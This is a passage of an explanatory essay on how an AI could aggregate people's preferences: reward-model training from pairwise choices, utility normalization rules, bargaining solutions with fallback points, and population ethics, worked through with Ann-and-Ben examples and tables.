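An AI that learned about people from data would face the same problem. If Ann chooses Bangkok over Amsterdam every time, the AI learns which city she prefers, but not by how much. It could offer her lotteries, as we did at the start, and work out the gaps between cities on her own scale. It still wouldn't know how her scale compares with Ben's.

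Developers of chatbots, as we saw, instead infer the gaps from how reliably people pick one response over another. They assume that people make random errors, and make more of them when two options are close. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone chooses x over y is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

A person chooses x 50% of the time if the utility gap is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Conversely, someone who chooses x 88% of the time must have a utility gap of 2.

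This lets us compare people's utilities only if we assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so that a gap of 1 means the same for everybody. Aouad and colleagues make this assumption in their work on estimating average utility. Suppose Ann and Ben care equally about getting x instead of y, but Ann reads both responses carefully while Ben answers on a crowded bus. If Ann picks x 88% of the time and Ben 73%, the model estimates Ann's gap as twice Ben's, and an AI that adds the results will give her wishes twice as much influence. Because the model uses noise as the common unit, its estimates reflect how consistently people choose as much as how strongly they feel.

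Forced choices, which Benavoli and colleagues criticize, add another distortion. If Ann can't compare two responses and picks each half the time, the model assigns them the same utility for her.

### What pooled feedback adds up

Developers often pool everyone's choices and fit a single score to them. Aouad and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which 70% of users prefer response x to y by 1, and the other 30% prefer y by 10. On average, x is worse by 2.3 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10). But about 51% of all choices favor x, because the majority picks it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. The fitted score therefore ranks x higher. If the minority preferred y by 100 instead, the average loss from x would be 29.3, but the choices would be almost exactly the same.

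More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the same 51% would appear if every user preferred x by about 0.05, in which case x would be the better response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this ambiguity arises under any noise model except one in which the chance of a user choosing x rises linearly with how much the user prefers it.

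The pooled score tracks a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Mathematicians had known versions of this link for decades before Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to language model training in a 2024 paper. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual rate, and a higher pooled score always means a higher predicted rate. The pooled scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

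Suppose people compare three responses in pairs and always choose the one they prefer. If 60% of them rank x first, y second and z third, and 40% rank y first, z second and x third, then x wins 60% of its comparisons and y wins 70%. The pooled score puts y on top, even if the 60% care enormously about getting x. Without z, x would beat y by 60% to 40%, so adding an unpopular third response reverses the order of x and y. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of a response can have a similar effect, which matters for language models because they generate many versions of the same answer.

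Borda scores at least respect unanimity, but real reward models may not, because they can't score each response independently. They calculate scores from shared features, so fitting one comparison affects many others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for a simple class of such models, everybody can prefer one of two responses while the model scores the other higher. A system trained this way can fail Harsanyi's Pareto condition even if its developers never meant to overrule anyone.

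We can also describe pooled training as a sum of users' utilities with hidden weights. Under certain assumptions about the data, Aouad and colleagues show that pooled training weights each user by the variance of their choices. Someone who is split 50–50 has a variance of 0.25, and someone who chooses the same response 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05. The person with the clearer preference therefore gets about a fifth as much weight as the other, which nobody trying to add up utilities would choose.

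### Recovering the average

Aouad and colleagues' Sign Estimator changes how training penalizes errors. In the standard method, the penalty grows as the score makes the observed choices less likely. The Sign Estimator's penalty depends only on whether the response the user chose has the higher score. With enough data, the resulting score ranks every pair as the majority does, if any single score can.

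This gives the right order if people's tastes are symmetric around the average, so that each user who likes x more than average has a counterpart who likes it less than average by the same amount. When the average user is indifferent between x and y, these differences cancel out and the choices split evenly. When the average user prefers x, more than half of all choices favor x.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot response to the other in each of 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person's probabilities and treated the average of the 200 functions as the true one. Each function is a list of 2,880 numbers, so they could measure an estimate's error as its angle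 from the true function, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation.

| | Standard training | Sign Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with the variance of people's utilities multiplied by 12 | 18% | 11% |

The paper's text reports that disagreement fell by about 40%, but its unrounded figures of 11.6% and 8.2% give a drop of 29%. The simulated tastes weren't symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its main assumption. It also did better than a method that sorted users into groups and modeled each group separately.

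But the Sign Estimator doesn't solve the example in which 30% of users prefer y by 10. About 51% of choices favor x, so it ranks x above y, as standard training does. Tastes in that example are far from symmetric, and a small minority has a great deal at stake, which is when we would most want strength of preference to count. We also can't tell from the test whether the average uses a fair common unit. Aouad and colleagues derived the true utilities from choice probabilities, again assuming equal noise, so a simulated person who answered less consistently had smaller utilities from the start.

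### Asking people for more

Halpern and colleagues review ways to collect better information about people's preferences. If everyone compares the same two responses once and the choices split evenly, the users might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each response. Asking each person twice helps distinguish these cases, because indifferent users will often contradict themselves while users with strong preferences will repeat their answer. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of tastes. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help, and so can recording how long they take, since people may choose faster when they care more. Each method still has to assume that something is the same for everyone. For example, someone may take longer to choose because they read slowly, not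 because they are indifferent.

With only one comparison per person, even the best method can do badly. Halpern and colleagues assume utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number η to measure how sharply people's choices respond to gaps in utility. They report that when η is large, every method has cases in which the best response gives at least about η/2 times the average utility that the method achieves. For standard training, that ratio can be about η or higher. Even this measure of the loss assumes that everyone's utilities fit the same range and that everyone has the same η.

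In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) give another description of pooled training. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and that the questions in training resemble those the model will face in use. On average, the trained model then affects everyone's welfare as if it answered each question by copying a randomly chosen labeler's choice. If labelers choose without error, only the direction of their preferences matters, and a person's influence depends on how often developers ask them.

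One advantage of ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is that nobody gains by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if choices are free of error, a random-labeler rule gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. They also prove that the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility, because a majority with a weak preference can outvote a few people who care a great deal. An AI that asked people how much they cared could avoid this loss, but it would need some way to stop them from exaggerating.

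Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find the worst case in the four sets of human choices they studied. In trolley problems and comparisons of chatbot responses, people disagreed mainly about which option was better. In decisions about kidney allocation and food donations, they mostly agreed on the better option but differed in how strongly they preferred it. However, the study estimates strength of preference from how consistently each person chose, so some of those differences may just be differences in how carefully people answered. The method can find the model with the highest weighted total utility, but the designer has to supply the weights.

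## Which normalization should fix the weights?

Even if nobody can establish whether Ann or Ben cares more, a designer can adopt a fixed procedure for setting each person's unit. A normalization rescales people's VNM utilities so that some feature, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes, is the same for everyone. The planner then adds the rescaled utilities, which settles Harsanyi's weights. Caradonna and Raines found many valid common units, so the case for any one normalization has to come from somewhere else, usually from an idea of fairness.

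We can compare the rules by applying them to a close dispute. Ann and Ben share a vacant lot and could build a pool, plant quince trees, plant roses or do nothing.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Pool (P) | 1 | 0 |
| Quince orchard (Q) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Rose garden (R) | 0 | 1 |
| Scrub (S) | 0 | 0 |

Ann wants a pool and slightly likes quinces, while Ben wants a garden of any kind. If we leave Ben's utilities alone and multiply Ann's by w, the pool's total utility is w and the quince orchard's is 0.05w + 1. The pool therefore wins if w is above about 1.05, and the orchard wins if w is below that.

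### From worst to best

The simplest rule sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1:

u′(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Adding these numbers gives relative utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber trace the idea to Arrow's 1951 book, which credits it to Abraham Kaplan. Ann's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the orchard wins with a total of 1.05, against 1 each for the pool and the roses.

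The rule resembles giving each person one vote, since nobody can dominate the total just by having large numbers. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) collects reasons of this kind and adds one that involves no comparison between people. Suppose an outcome achieves 90% of the highest possible normalized total. No available alternative can then raise everyone's utility by more than about 11%, because its total would exceed the maximum. This stays true if we rescale anybody's utilities. But the same proof works for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer these.

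Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens published a well-known derivation of relative utilitarianism in 1999, using axioms about how society's ranking should respond when people's preferences change. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive it by adding a single axiom to Harsanyi's own setting. They measure the strength of a preference as a difference in probability, which is the same as a gap on the 0-to-1 scale, so Ann's preference for the pool over the orchard has a strength of 0.95. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have equally strong but opposing preferences about them and everyone else is indifferent.

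This axiom is enough to explain why the orchard wins. Replacing the roses with a pool takes Ann from her worst outcome to her best and Ben from his best to his worst, so the planner must be indifferent between the pool and the roses. Ann prefers the orchard to the roses and Ben is indifferent between them, so by strong Pareto the orchard is better than the roses, and therefore better than the pool.

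The general proof is almost as short. By Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If each person has some preference about which everyone else is indifferent, then for any two people we can find a pair of lotteries on which they disagree with the same strength d and everyone else is indifferent. Society must then be indifferent too, so w₁d − w₂d = 0 and the two weights are equal. Mongin and d'Aspremont had thought it impossible to derive equal weights without asking what would happen if people swapped preferences. Karni and Weymark derive them without that question by adding information about strength of preference.

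That information is also open to challenge. The axiom assumes more than plain impartiality, because it yields relative utilitarianism only if "equally strong" means equal on the 0-to-1 scale. Karni and Weymark offer three defenses of this measure, including that a probability is a natural way to express strength, but concede that all three are contentious. They also accept that the rule treats people as having the same capacity for well-being whether or not they do, which they, like Robbins, regard as an ethical postulate. This postulate rejects the claim of the Brahmin who said he had ten times the capacity of other people. But if Ann's worst outcome is a dull holiday and Ben's is torture, the rule also treats the two as equally bad.

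### Giving everyone an equal say

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord look for a better rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mostly about a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but comparing theories requires a common scale for the same reason that comparing people's utilities does.

They object to the range rule mainly because it uses only each theory's highest and lowest values. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family with a lie. If both theories have the same range, lying is as wrong on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. Sophie must then tell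 the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

People can differ in the same way. One voter might care only about whether a future has fox hunting, while another ranks futures on a fine scale from hell to utopia. The range rule gives the first voter's single issue as much weight as the second voter's difference between hell and utopia, so the first voter will nearly always win when the two disagree about fox hunting.

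Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively recommend making the variance of everyone's utilities equal. Variance is the average squared distance from a person's mean utility, and its square root is the standard deviation, σ. The rule is

u′(x) = u(x) / σ.

Most of Ann's utilities are close to 0, so their standard deviation is 0.43, compared with 0.5 for Ben's. After each person's utilities are divided by their standard deviation, the pool scores 2.35 and the orchard 2.12, so this planner builds the pool.

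Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for equalizing variance. One starts from the fact that a person who is indifferent between all outcomes doesn't affect how a sum of utilities ranks them. If we treat a person's utilities as coordinates, somebody who gives two outcomes utilities of −4 and 1 is at the point (−4, 1), and indifferent people are on the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. The point (−4, 1) is 3.5 from the diagonal and (4, 1) is 2.1 from it, so the person at the first point has more say. Equalizing these distances is the same as equalizing variance. However, this assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, the argument supports the range rule instead, and if we add up the differences, it supports equalizing people's average distance from their median utility. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit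 that straight-line distance is not obviously the right one.

The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. If a person's "say" is the chance that a very slight increase in their weight changes the decision, everyone has an equal say when we equalize the mean difference, which is the average gap in a person's utility between two outcomes drawn at random. But people also care how much they gain from changing a decision. If we count that gain, and measure it on the same scale that we use to make the decision, equal say again requires equal variance.

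I find an equal say more convincing for people than for theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues come close to agreeing when they raise the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Even for people, though, an equal say is a rule for sharing power. If we somehow knew that Ben suffered far more than Ann, equalizing their variances would discard that knowledge.

Two other rules began as objections to the range rule. Sen pointed out that we could just as well equalize the gap between the average and the worst outcome, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't use the gap between the best and the average. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is drawn to Sepielli's version in his essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. His reason is that a random choice gives a person the average outcome, and an agent with a single goal tries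 to get from there to the best.

Armstrong also interprets such gaps as the amount of utility a person would give up to control the decision. To take the decision from a random process, Ann would give up at most 0.74 and Ben 0.5. To take it from an enemy who wanted the exact opposite, each would give up 1. Equalizing the first amount gives Sepielli's rule, and equalizing the second gives the range rule.

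### An option that nobody wants

Now suppose someone mentions that the lot could also become a tire dump (T). Ann considers this no worse than scrub, so her utility for it is 0. Ben would hate it, so his is −1. None of the rules selects the dump. But Ben's utilities now run from −1 to 1, so the range rule halves them and adds 0.5 to fit them between 0 and 1. The pool scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the orchard 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. The planner switches from the orchard to the pool because the options now include one that Ben likes even less than the pool.

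| What the rule makes equal | Ann's weight ÷ Ben's | Choice | The same, with the dump | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1.00 | Orchard | 2.00 | **Pool** |
| Best minus average | 0.68 | Orchard | 1.01 | Orchard |
| Average minus worst | 1.90 | Pool | 5.71 | Pool |
| Variance | 1.17 | Pool | 1.89 | Pool |
| Mean difference | 1.31 | Pool | 2.44 | Pool |

The dump raises Ann's relative weight under all five rules, but it changes the choice only under the range rule. A person with a lot to fear has less influence over everything else. Armstrong suspects that counting the worst outcome leaves a planner open to extortion.

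A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested scaling utilities so that an extra dollar counts the same for everyone, which would keep terrible but remote possibilities from affecting the scale. But if people's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, someone with 100 times as much money gets 100 times the weight, because an extra dollar matters so little to them. The commenter noticed that the rule can also leave someone with nothing. If the planner spends less on a person, each dollar matters more to them, so their weight falls and the planner spends even less on them.

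The planner might avoid the problem by normalizing over only the options it really has, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who call this narrow normalization, show that it can make the planner's choices cyclic. When there are only two options, every rule in the table gives everybody the same utility difference between them, so adding up utilities amounts to a majority vote. Suppose that, from best to worst, one person ranks pool, orchard, roses, another ranks orchard, roses, pool, and a third ranks roses, pool, orchard. The planner will choose the pool over the orchard, the orchard over the roses and the roses over the pool, each time by two to one.

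Narrow normalization also removes information about how much each person has at stake. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's utility so that the worse of these two options is 0 and the better is 1, x has a total utility of 4 and y has a total of 1. To see how little the extra toy matters, we have to look at options that aren't available, such as ones in which each of the other children dies.

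Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' broad alternative normalizes over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely each seemed before the agent had any evidence. They admit that hardly anyone could calculate this, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice right, not a method for choosing. That reply is less helpful to an engineer, who has to give the AI a specific probability distribution over decisions.

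### What counts as the context?

Peitler and Schlag ask how much of this dependence on other options a planner must accept. Ideally, removing an option from the menu would never change the ranking of the rest, and preferences about options outside the menu would never matter. They show that a planner who satisfies the VNM axioms and strong Pareto and treats people alike can't meet both conditions in every case. So they relax one condition at a time and only as far as necessary.

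They call an option comparable if, for each person, some lottery over the other options would be exactly as good. A second pool with different tiles is comparable, but the dump isn't, because no other option is as bad for Ben. If adding or removing comparable options can't affect the ranking, but other options on the menu can, the planner must scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the current menu. If the menu can't affect the ranking, but preferences about non-comparable options outside it can, the planner must scale them from 0 to 1 over everything possible in the setting. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people. So if the dump is possible but not on the menu, a planner using the first scale plants the orchard, and one using the second builds the pool.

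Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together. For public policy they recommend normalizing over the whole setting, because governments often decide on one proposal at a time and should be consistent across proposals. An AI sovereign would have the same reason to use the whole setting.

Peitler and Schlag's example is a law against charging different customers different prices. A company with no production costs sells to students and adults. It would charge students $20 and adults $35 without the law, and everyone $30 with it. Economists usually measure the benefit to buyers by consumer surplus, which is how much more than the price they would have been willing to pay. Peitler and Schlag instead score each buyer from 0, for not being able to afford anything, to 1, for a price equal to the cost of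 production.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total | Student's score | Adult's score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | **$82,500** | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Total surplus favors one price, but if there are as many students as adults, the normalized scores favor separate prices. If students make up less than about 29% of the buyers, both measures favor one price. The adults could in principle pay the students enough to leave both groups better off under one price, but nobody will arrange those payments.

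The setting here has natural limits, because a company won't sell below cost, but the possible futures of humanity have none. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, and they advise using only their two rules. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count as possible. If these include eternal torture, then for anyone who dreads it, the normalized difference between a good job and a bad one shrinks to almost nothing. People who dread it less, perhaps because they can't imagine it as vividly, will have more influence over decisions about jobs.

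### Duplicates and distant stars

Armstrong's essay compares the five rules in the earlier table on three properties. No rule beat the others on all three, but the crudest rule did surprisingly well.

| | Range | Best minus average | Average minus worst | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite preferences get the same weight | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate options make no difference | Yes | No | No | No | No |
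| Irrelevant information makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a third neighbor wants the exact opposite of whatever Ann wants. We might expect the two to cancel out, and they do under variance normalization, which gives them equal weight. Sepielli's rule gives the neighbor 2.8 times Ann's weight, because most of the neighbor's utilities are bunched just below the best one, while Sen's rule gives Ann 2.8 times the neighbor's weight. Giving the neighbor full weight, as variance does, raises another problem when the neighbor opposes Ann out of plain hostility.

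To test the effect of duplicate options, we can replace the dump with a second pool that differs from the first only in the color of its tiles, which neither Ann nor Ben cares about. Ann now has two excellent options out of five, which increases the spread of her utilities. Under variance normalization, her weight drops from 1.17 times Ben's to 1.02 times, and the planner switches from the pool Ann wanted to the orchard. The planner also makes this switch under the mean difference rule and Sen's rule.

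Irrelevant information has a similar effect. Suppose one of the planner's decisions matters only to Ben, and before making it the planner sees whether a distant star looks red or blue, with equal chances. The planner can now adopt new policies, such as doing what Ben wants if the star is red and the opposite if it is blue. These policies are middling for Ben, so they reduce the variance of his utility across all policies. If nearly everything he cares about depends on this decision, the variance falls by almost half and his weight rises by about 41%. Armstrong considers this a big worry because there is always some trivial fact the planner could observe.

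Defenders of variance normalization can reply that we shouldn't count options equally. If the two pools together get the share that one pool had, the duplicate changes nothing. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues attach a probability to each option. The reply works, but whoever decides that two pools are one option, or that tire dumps deserve a share of 1% rather than 20%, is also deciding how much Ann counts.

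None of the five rules is fully independent of irrelevant options, and under each, people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Armstrong's 2019 post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes another rule and lists desirable properties that the rule "may or may not have."

### Bargaining from a fallback

The rules so far set each person's scale without looking at anyone else's preferences. Bargaining solutions consider everybody's utilities together, but they need a fallback point, which is what each person gets if there is no agreement. If d₁ and d₂ are Ann's and Ben's utilities at the fallback, the Nash solution is the option, or lottery, with the highest value of

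(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose the lot stays as scrub if Ann and Ben can't agree, so both fallbacks are 0. If the planner builds the pool with probability p and plants the orchard otherwise, Ann expects 0.05 + 0.95p and Ben expects 1 − p. The product is highest when p is about 47%, which gives Ben 0.53 and Ann 0.50, compared with the 0.05 she got from maximizing the sum.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most that each person could get without pushing the other below the fallback. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of their possible gain,

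(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂),

and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here, the pool gets a probability of 49%, and Ann and Ben each expect 0.51. Peitler and Schlag apply this solution only to two people, which is a serious limitation for a planner with eight billion.

The two solutions differ more when one person has better prospects than the other. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $200, care only about the expected amount of money, and get nothing if they disagree. Both solutions give them $100 each. Now suppose a rule forbids Ben from taking more than $100. The Nash solution doesn't change, because it already gave Ben no more than $100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $133 and Ben $67, because her maximum is now twice his. Some people will think Ben's lost opportunities are irrelevant, and others will think better prospects should strengthen a person's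 claim.

Neither solution needs a common unit, which is their main advantage. But both can favor a lottery over each of its prizes, as in Diamond's kidney case. Peitler and Schlag use this to prove that neither solution can come from a planner with VNM preferences.

A rule can add utilities and still use a fallback. In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) sets each person's utility to 0 at the fallback and 1 at their best outcome among those that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, then adds the utilities. He gives two arguments for this rule. In the first, an arbitrator chooses between bargaining solutions. If the arbitrator is indifferent between always giving everything to Ann and always giving everything to Ben, and meets two further conditions, the arbitrator ranks no solution above this one. In the second, people choose a rule for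 a long series of future bargains without knowing which role they will have in each. For a certain class of random bargains, this rule gives them the highest expected utility of any rule that doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility.

With scrub as the fallback, Pivato's rule selects the orchard, and adding the dump to the list makes no difference, because Ben would never agree to it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't change either. Whether this solves the problem of unwanted options depends on who controls the fallback. Suppose Ann can turn the lot into a dump if the talks fail, which she would mind no more than leaving it as scrub.

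| | Chance of the pool if the fallback is scrub | Chance of the pool if the fallback is the dump |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 47% | 97% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 49% | 66% |
| Pivato's sum | 0% | 100% |

An AI that took people's threats as the fallback would favor whoever could do the most damage at the least cost to themselves.

### Should anyone be worse off than without the AI?

A designer might therefore choose the fallback on people's behalf, and the obvious choice is what would happen if the AI didn't exist. The AI could then maximize any weighted sum of utilities, as long as it left nobody with a lower expected utility than they would have had without it. In the earlier example, this condition protected the person who wanted staples from an AI that would have filled the universe with paperclips.

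The condition limits the damage that badly chosen weights can do. Suppose that without the AI, Ann and Ben would fight over the lot. Each would have a 30% chance of getting their way, and otherwise the lot would stay as scrub. Both would then have an expected utility of 0.3. To leave neither of them worse off, a planner choosing between pool and orchard has to give the pool a probability between 26% and 70%, so neither person can lose everything, whatever weights the designer picks.

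But the weights still determine who benefits. With equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale, the planner prefers the orchard, so it gives the pool the smallest chance it can, 26%. Ann's expected utility is 0.30, the same as she would have had from fighting, while Ben's is 0.74. Ann might well resent this AI, even though she has no reason to resist it.

A deeper objection is that some starting positions are unjust. If Ben has already planted his roses, any chance of a pool would make him worse off, so all the planner can do for Ann is replace roses with quinces. If Ann has already built her pool, the planner can do nothing for Ben. The condition favors whoever acted first, even if they used fraud. The kidnapper who would lose a captive was one example, and a dictator who would lose a country is another. An AI that followed the condition would have to compensate the kidnapper to free the captive.

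We could replace the actual starting position with a fair fallback, such as an equal division of resources or the favorite outcome of a randomly chosen person. For the lot, the second fallback is an even chance of pool or roses, which gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. The planner must then give the pool a chance between 47% and 50%, so the fallback nearly determines that chance before anyone chooses weights.

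This seems like the right direction when the status quo is a kidnapping, but it gives up the main attraction of the original condition. People who would do better without the AI would then have a reason to fight it, and they may be powerful. It also requires a prior judgment about what each person is entitled to, which normalization was supposed to let us avoid.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

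In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether ordinary people favor the sum or the Nash product. They asked online participants in the United States to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would help three equally large groups by different amounts, and participants had to choose the "best compromise." In one case, the amounts were reductions in the cost of a medical visit.

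| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Other versions used days of waiting, minutes of travel or years of life. The researchers generated 19,657 such problems from the numbers 1, 51 and 101, and found that the sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of them. They tested 18 of these, each in four versions with three participants per version, giving 216 answers. They repeated this with different visual aids. One chart showed each proposal as an area, which matches the sum, and another showed it as the volume of a box, which matches the product. Some participants saw one chart, some saw both and some saw neither.

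| Out of 216 answers | With charts | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's proposal | 145 to 165 | 116 |
| Chose the sum's proposal | 24 to 38 | 37 |

Guessing would give each proposal about 72. People favored the product even when they saw only the chart designed for the sum. They also favored it over maximin and over a range of formulas that subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum. According to Moore and colleagues, only one earlier study, from 1993, had compared the sum and the product directly. It found that participants were harder to push toward the sum.

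The participants without charts seem to have found the task hard. When the sum and the product favored the same proposal, they chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 64% to 76% for those with charts. The phrase "best compromise" may also have nudged people toward the even split. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal does the most good.

A bigger problem is that the experiment adds and multiplies dollars, days and minutes, while Harsanyi's theorem is about VNM utilities. Someone who thinks the first $50 off a bill matters more than the next $50 can choose proposal three and still be adding up utilities. So the results are good evidence that people dislike lopsided distributions of money and time, but a utilitarian could have predicted the same dislike.

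The experiment also did not test a normalized sum. If we set each group's best proposal to 1 and its worst to 0, proposal two scores 0 + 1 + 1 and proposal three scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5. Both total 2, so relative utilitarianism ranks them equally.

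## Whose preferences count, and which ones?

Every rule in the last section needs a list of people and a utility function for each of them. In the vacant lot example, the list was Ann and Ben. Harsanyi's theorem takes the list as given and assumes that both the people on it and their preferences stay fixed. The designers of an AI sovereign would have to choose who is on the list, and the AI could then change both who is on it and what those people want.

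### Who is on the list?

In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay explaining the theorem to people who want to do as much good as possible, Holden Karnofsky says that one of its weakest assumptions is that there is "a particular set of persons" who matter. The assumption sounds innocent, but the set could be all humans or all sentient beings, and it might include computer programs. Past decisions about who matters clearly left out people who should have counted, such as women, children, prisoners and slaves, whose interests utilitarians were often early to argue for.

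Strong Pareto requires a positive weight for everyone on the list, but the weight can be any size. Even very small weights can add up if the group is large enough. Karnofsky uses the term "utility legion" for a group so numerous that its interests outweigh everything else. Someone who gives a chicken 1% of a human's weight may still have to put chickens first if the same money would help more than 100 times as many chickens as humans. Karnofsky puts the number of insects at ten quintillion, which is more than a billion for every human. If each insect had a billionth of a person's weight, and as much at stake on its own scale as a person has on theirs, insects together would outweigh humanity.

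Digital minds raise a further problem, because people can copy them. If a program counts as a person and a company runs a million copies, the copies together have a million times the weight of one program, and they all want the same thing. We could make the copies share a single weight, but then each copy would count for less whenever the company made another, even if that copy could still suffer just as much.

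An AI could still take into account those whose preferences it didn't count directly. If Ann's preferences count and she cares about chickens, her concern is part of her utility and so part of the sum. The chickens' protection would then depend on how many people cared about them, and how much.

### When is another life good?

It is harder to decide how to count people who haven't been born. If only people alive today count, then, as Karnofsky notes, it would be fine to create a large number of people and make them suffer, as long as everyone alive today benefited. If we count everyone who might ever exist, we have to assign a utility to never existing. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson argue in *Harsanyi’s social aggregation theorem* (2003) that such a utility has no reasonable interpretation.

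Harsanyi's theorem can't settle whose preferences count because it only ranks options that contain the same people. An AI couldn't use it to choose between a future with 10 people whose lives have a utility of 8 each and one with 30 people at 3 each.

| | 10 people at 8 | 30 people at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 80 | **90** |
| Average utility | **8** | 3 |
| Total utility above a level of 1 | **70** | 60 |

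All three rules rank options exactly as Harsanyi's equally weighted sum does when the population is fixed, and they disagree only when the number of people changes.

Blackorby and colleagues extend the theorem by adding one principle. They assume there is a fixed level of utility c, which is zero or higher, such that adding a person at that level makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Suppose Ann will live whatever happens, but Ben will be born only if a coin lands heads. Ben has no expected utility, because he has no utility at all on tails. But the principle lets us add Ben to the tails outcome with a utility of c without changing that outcome's value. Ann and Ben now both exist either way, so we can apply the theorem for a fixed population. Together with a requirement to treat people alike, this means the planner must maximize the expected value of

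(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c),

where the sum covers everyone who exists in an outcome. Utility here measures a person's well-being over a whole life, and zero is a life that is as good for the person as one with no experiences.

We can add any constant to Ann's utilities without changing the planner's ranking only if the AI can't create people. If it can, adding 10 to everyone's utility makes each extra person worth 10 more, so ordinary VNM utilities aren't enough. Relative utilitarianism handles this especially badly because it sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and so never assigns anyone a negative utility. If c were 0, an AI using that scale would count a new life of almost constant torture as a small gain.

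Choosing c is difficult even with a sensible zero. If c is 0, then 800 billion people with a utility of 1 are better than 8 billion with a utility of 80. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. If c is 2, adding ten people with a utility of 1 counts as a loss of 10, while adding one person with a utility of −5 counts as a loss of 7. The AI would then create one miserable person to avoid creating ten whose lives were worth living.

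Maximizing the average avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can also favor creating the miserable person. If 8 billion people have a utility of 80, adding ten people at 1 lowers the average more than adding one person at −5. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) show another problem with the average in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, using an example like this one, in which a coin decides whether Ann is born and Ben exists either way.

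| | Heads: Ann | Heads: Ben | Tails: Ann | Tails: Ben | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 1 | 1 | Not born | 7 | **4** |
| Second plan | 1 | 9 | Not born | 1 | 3 |

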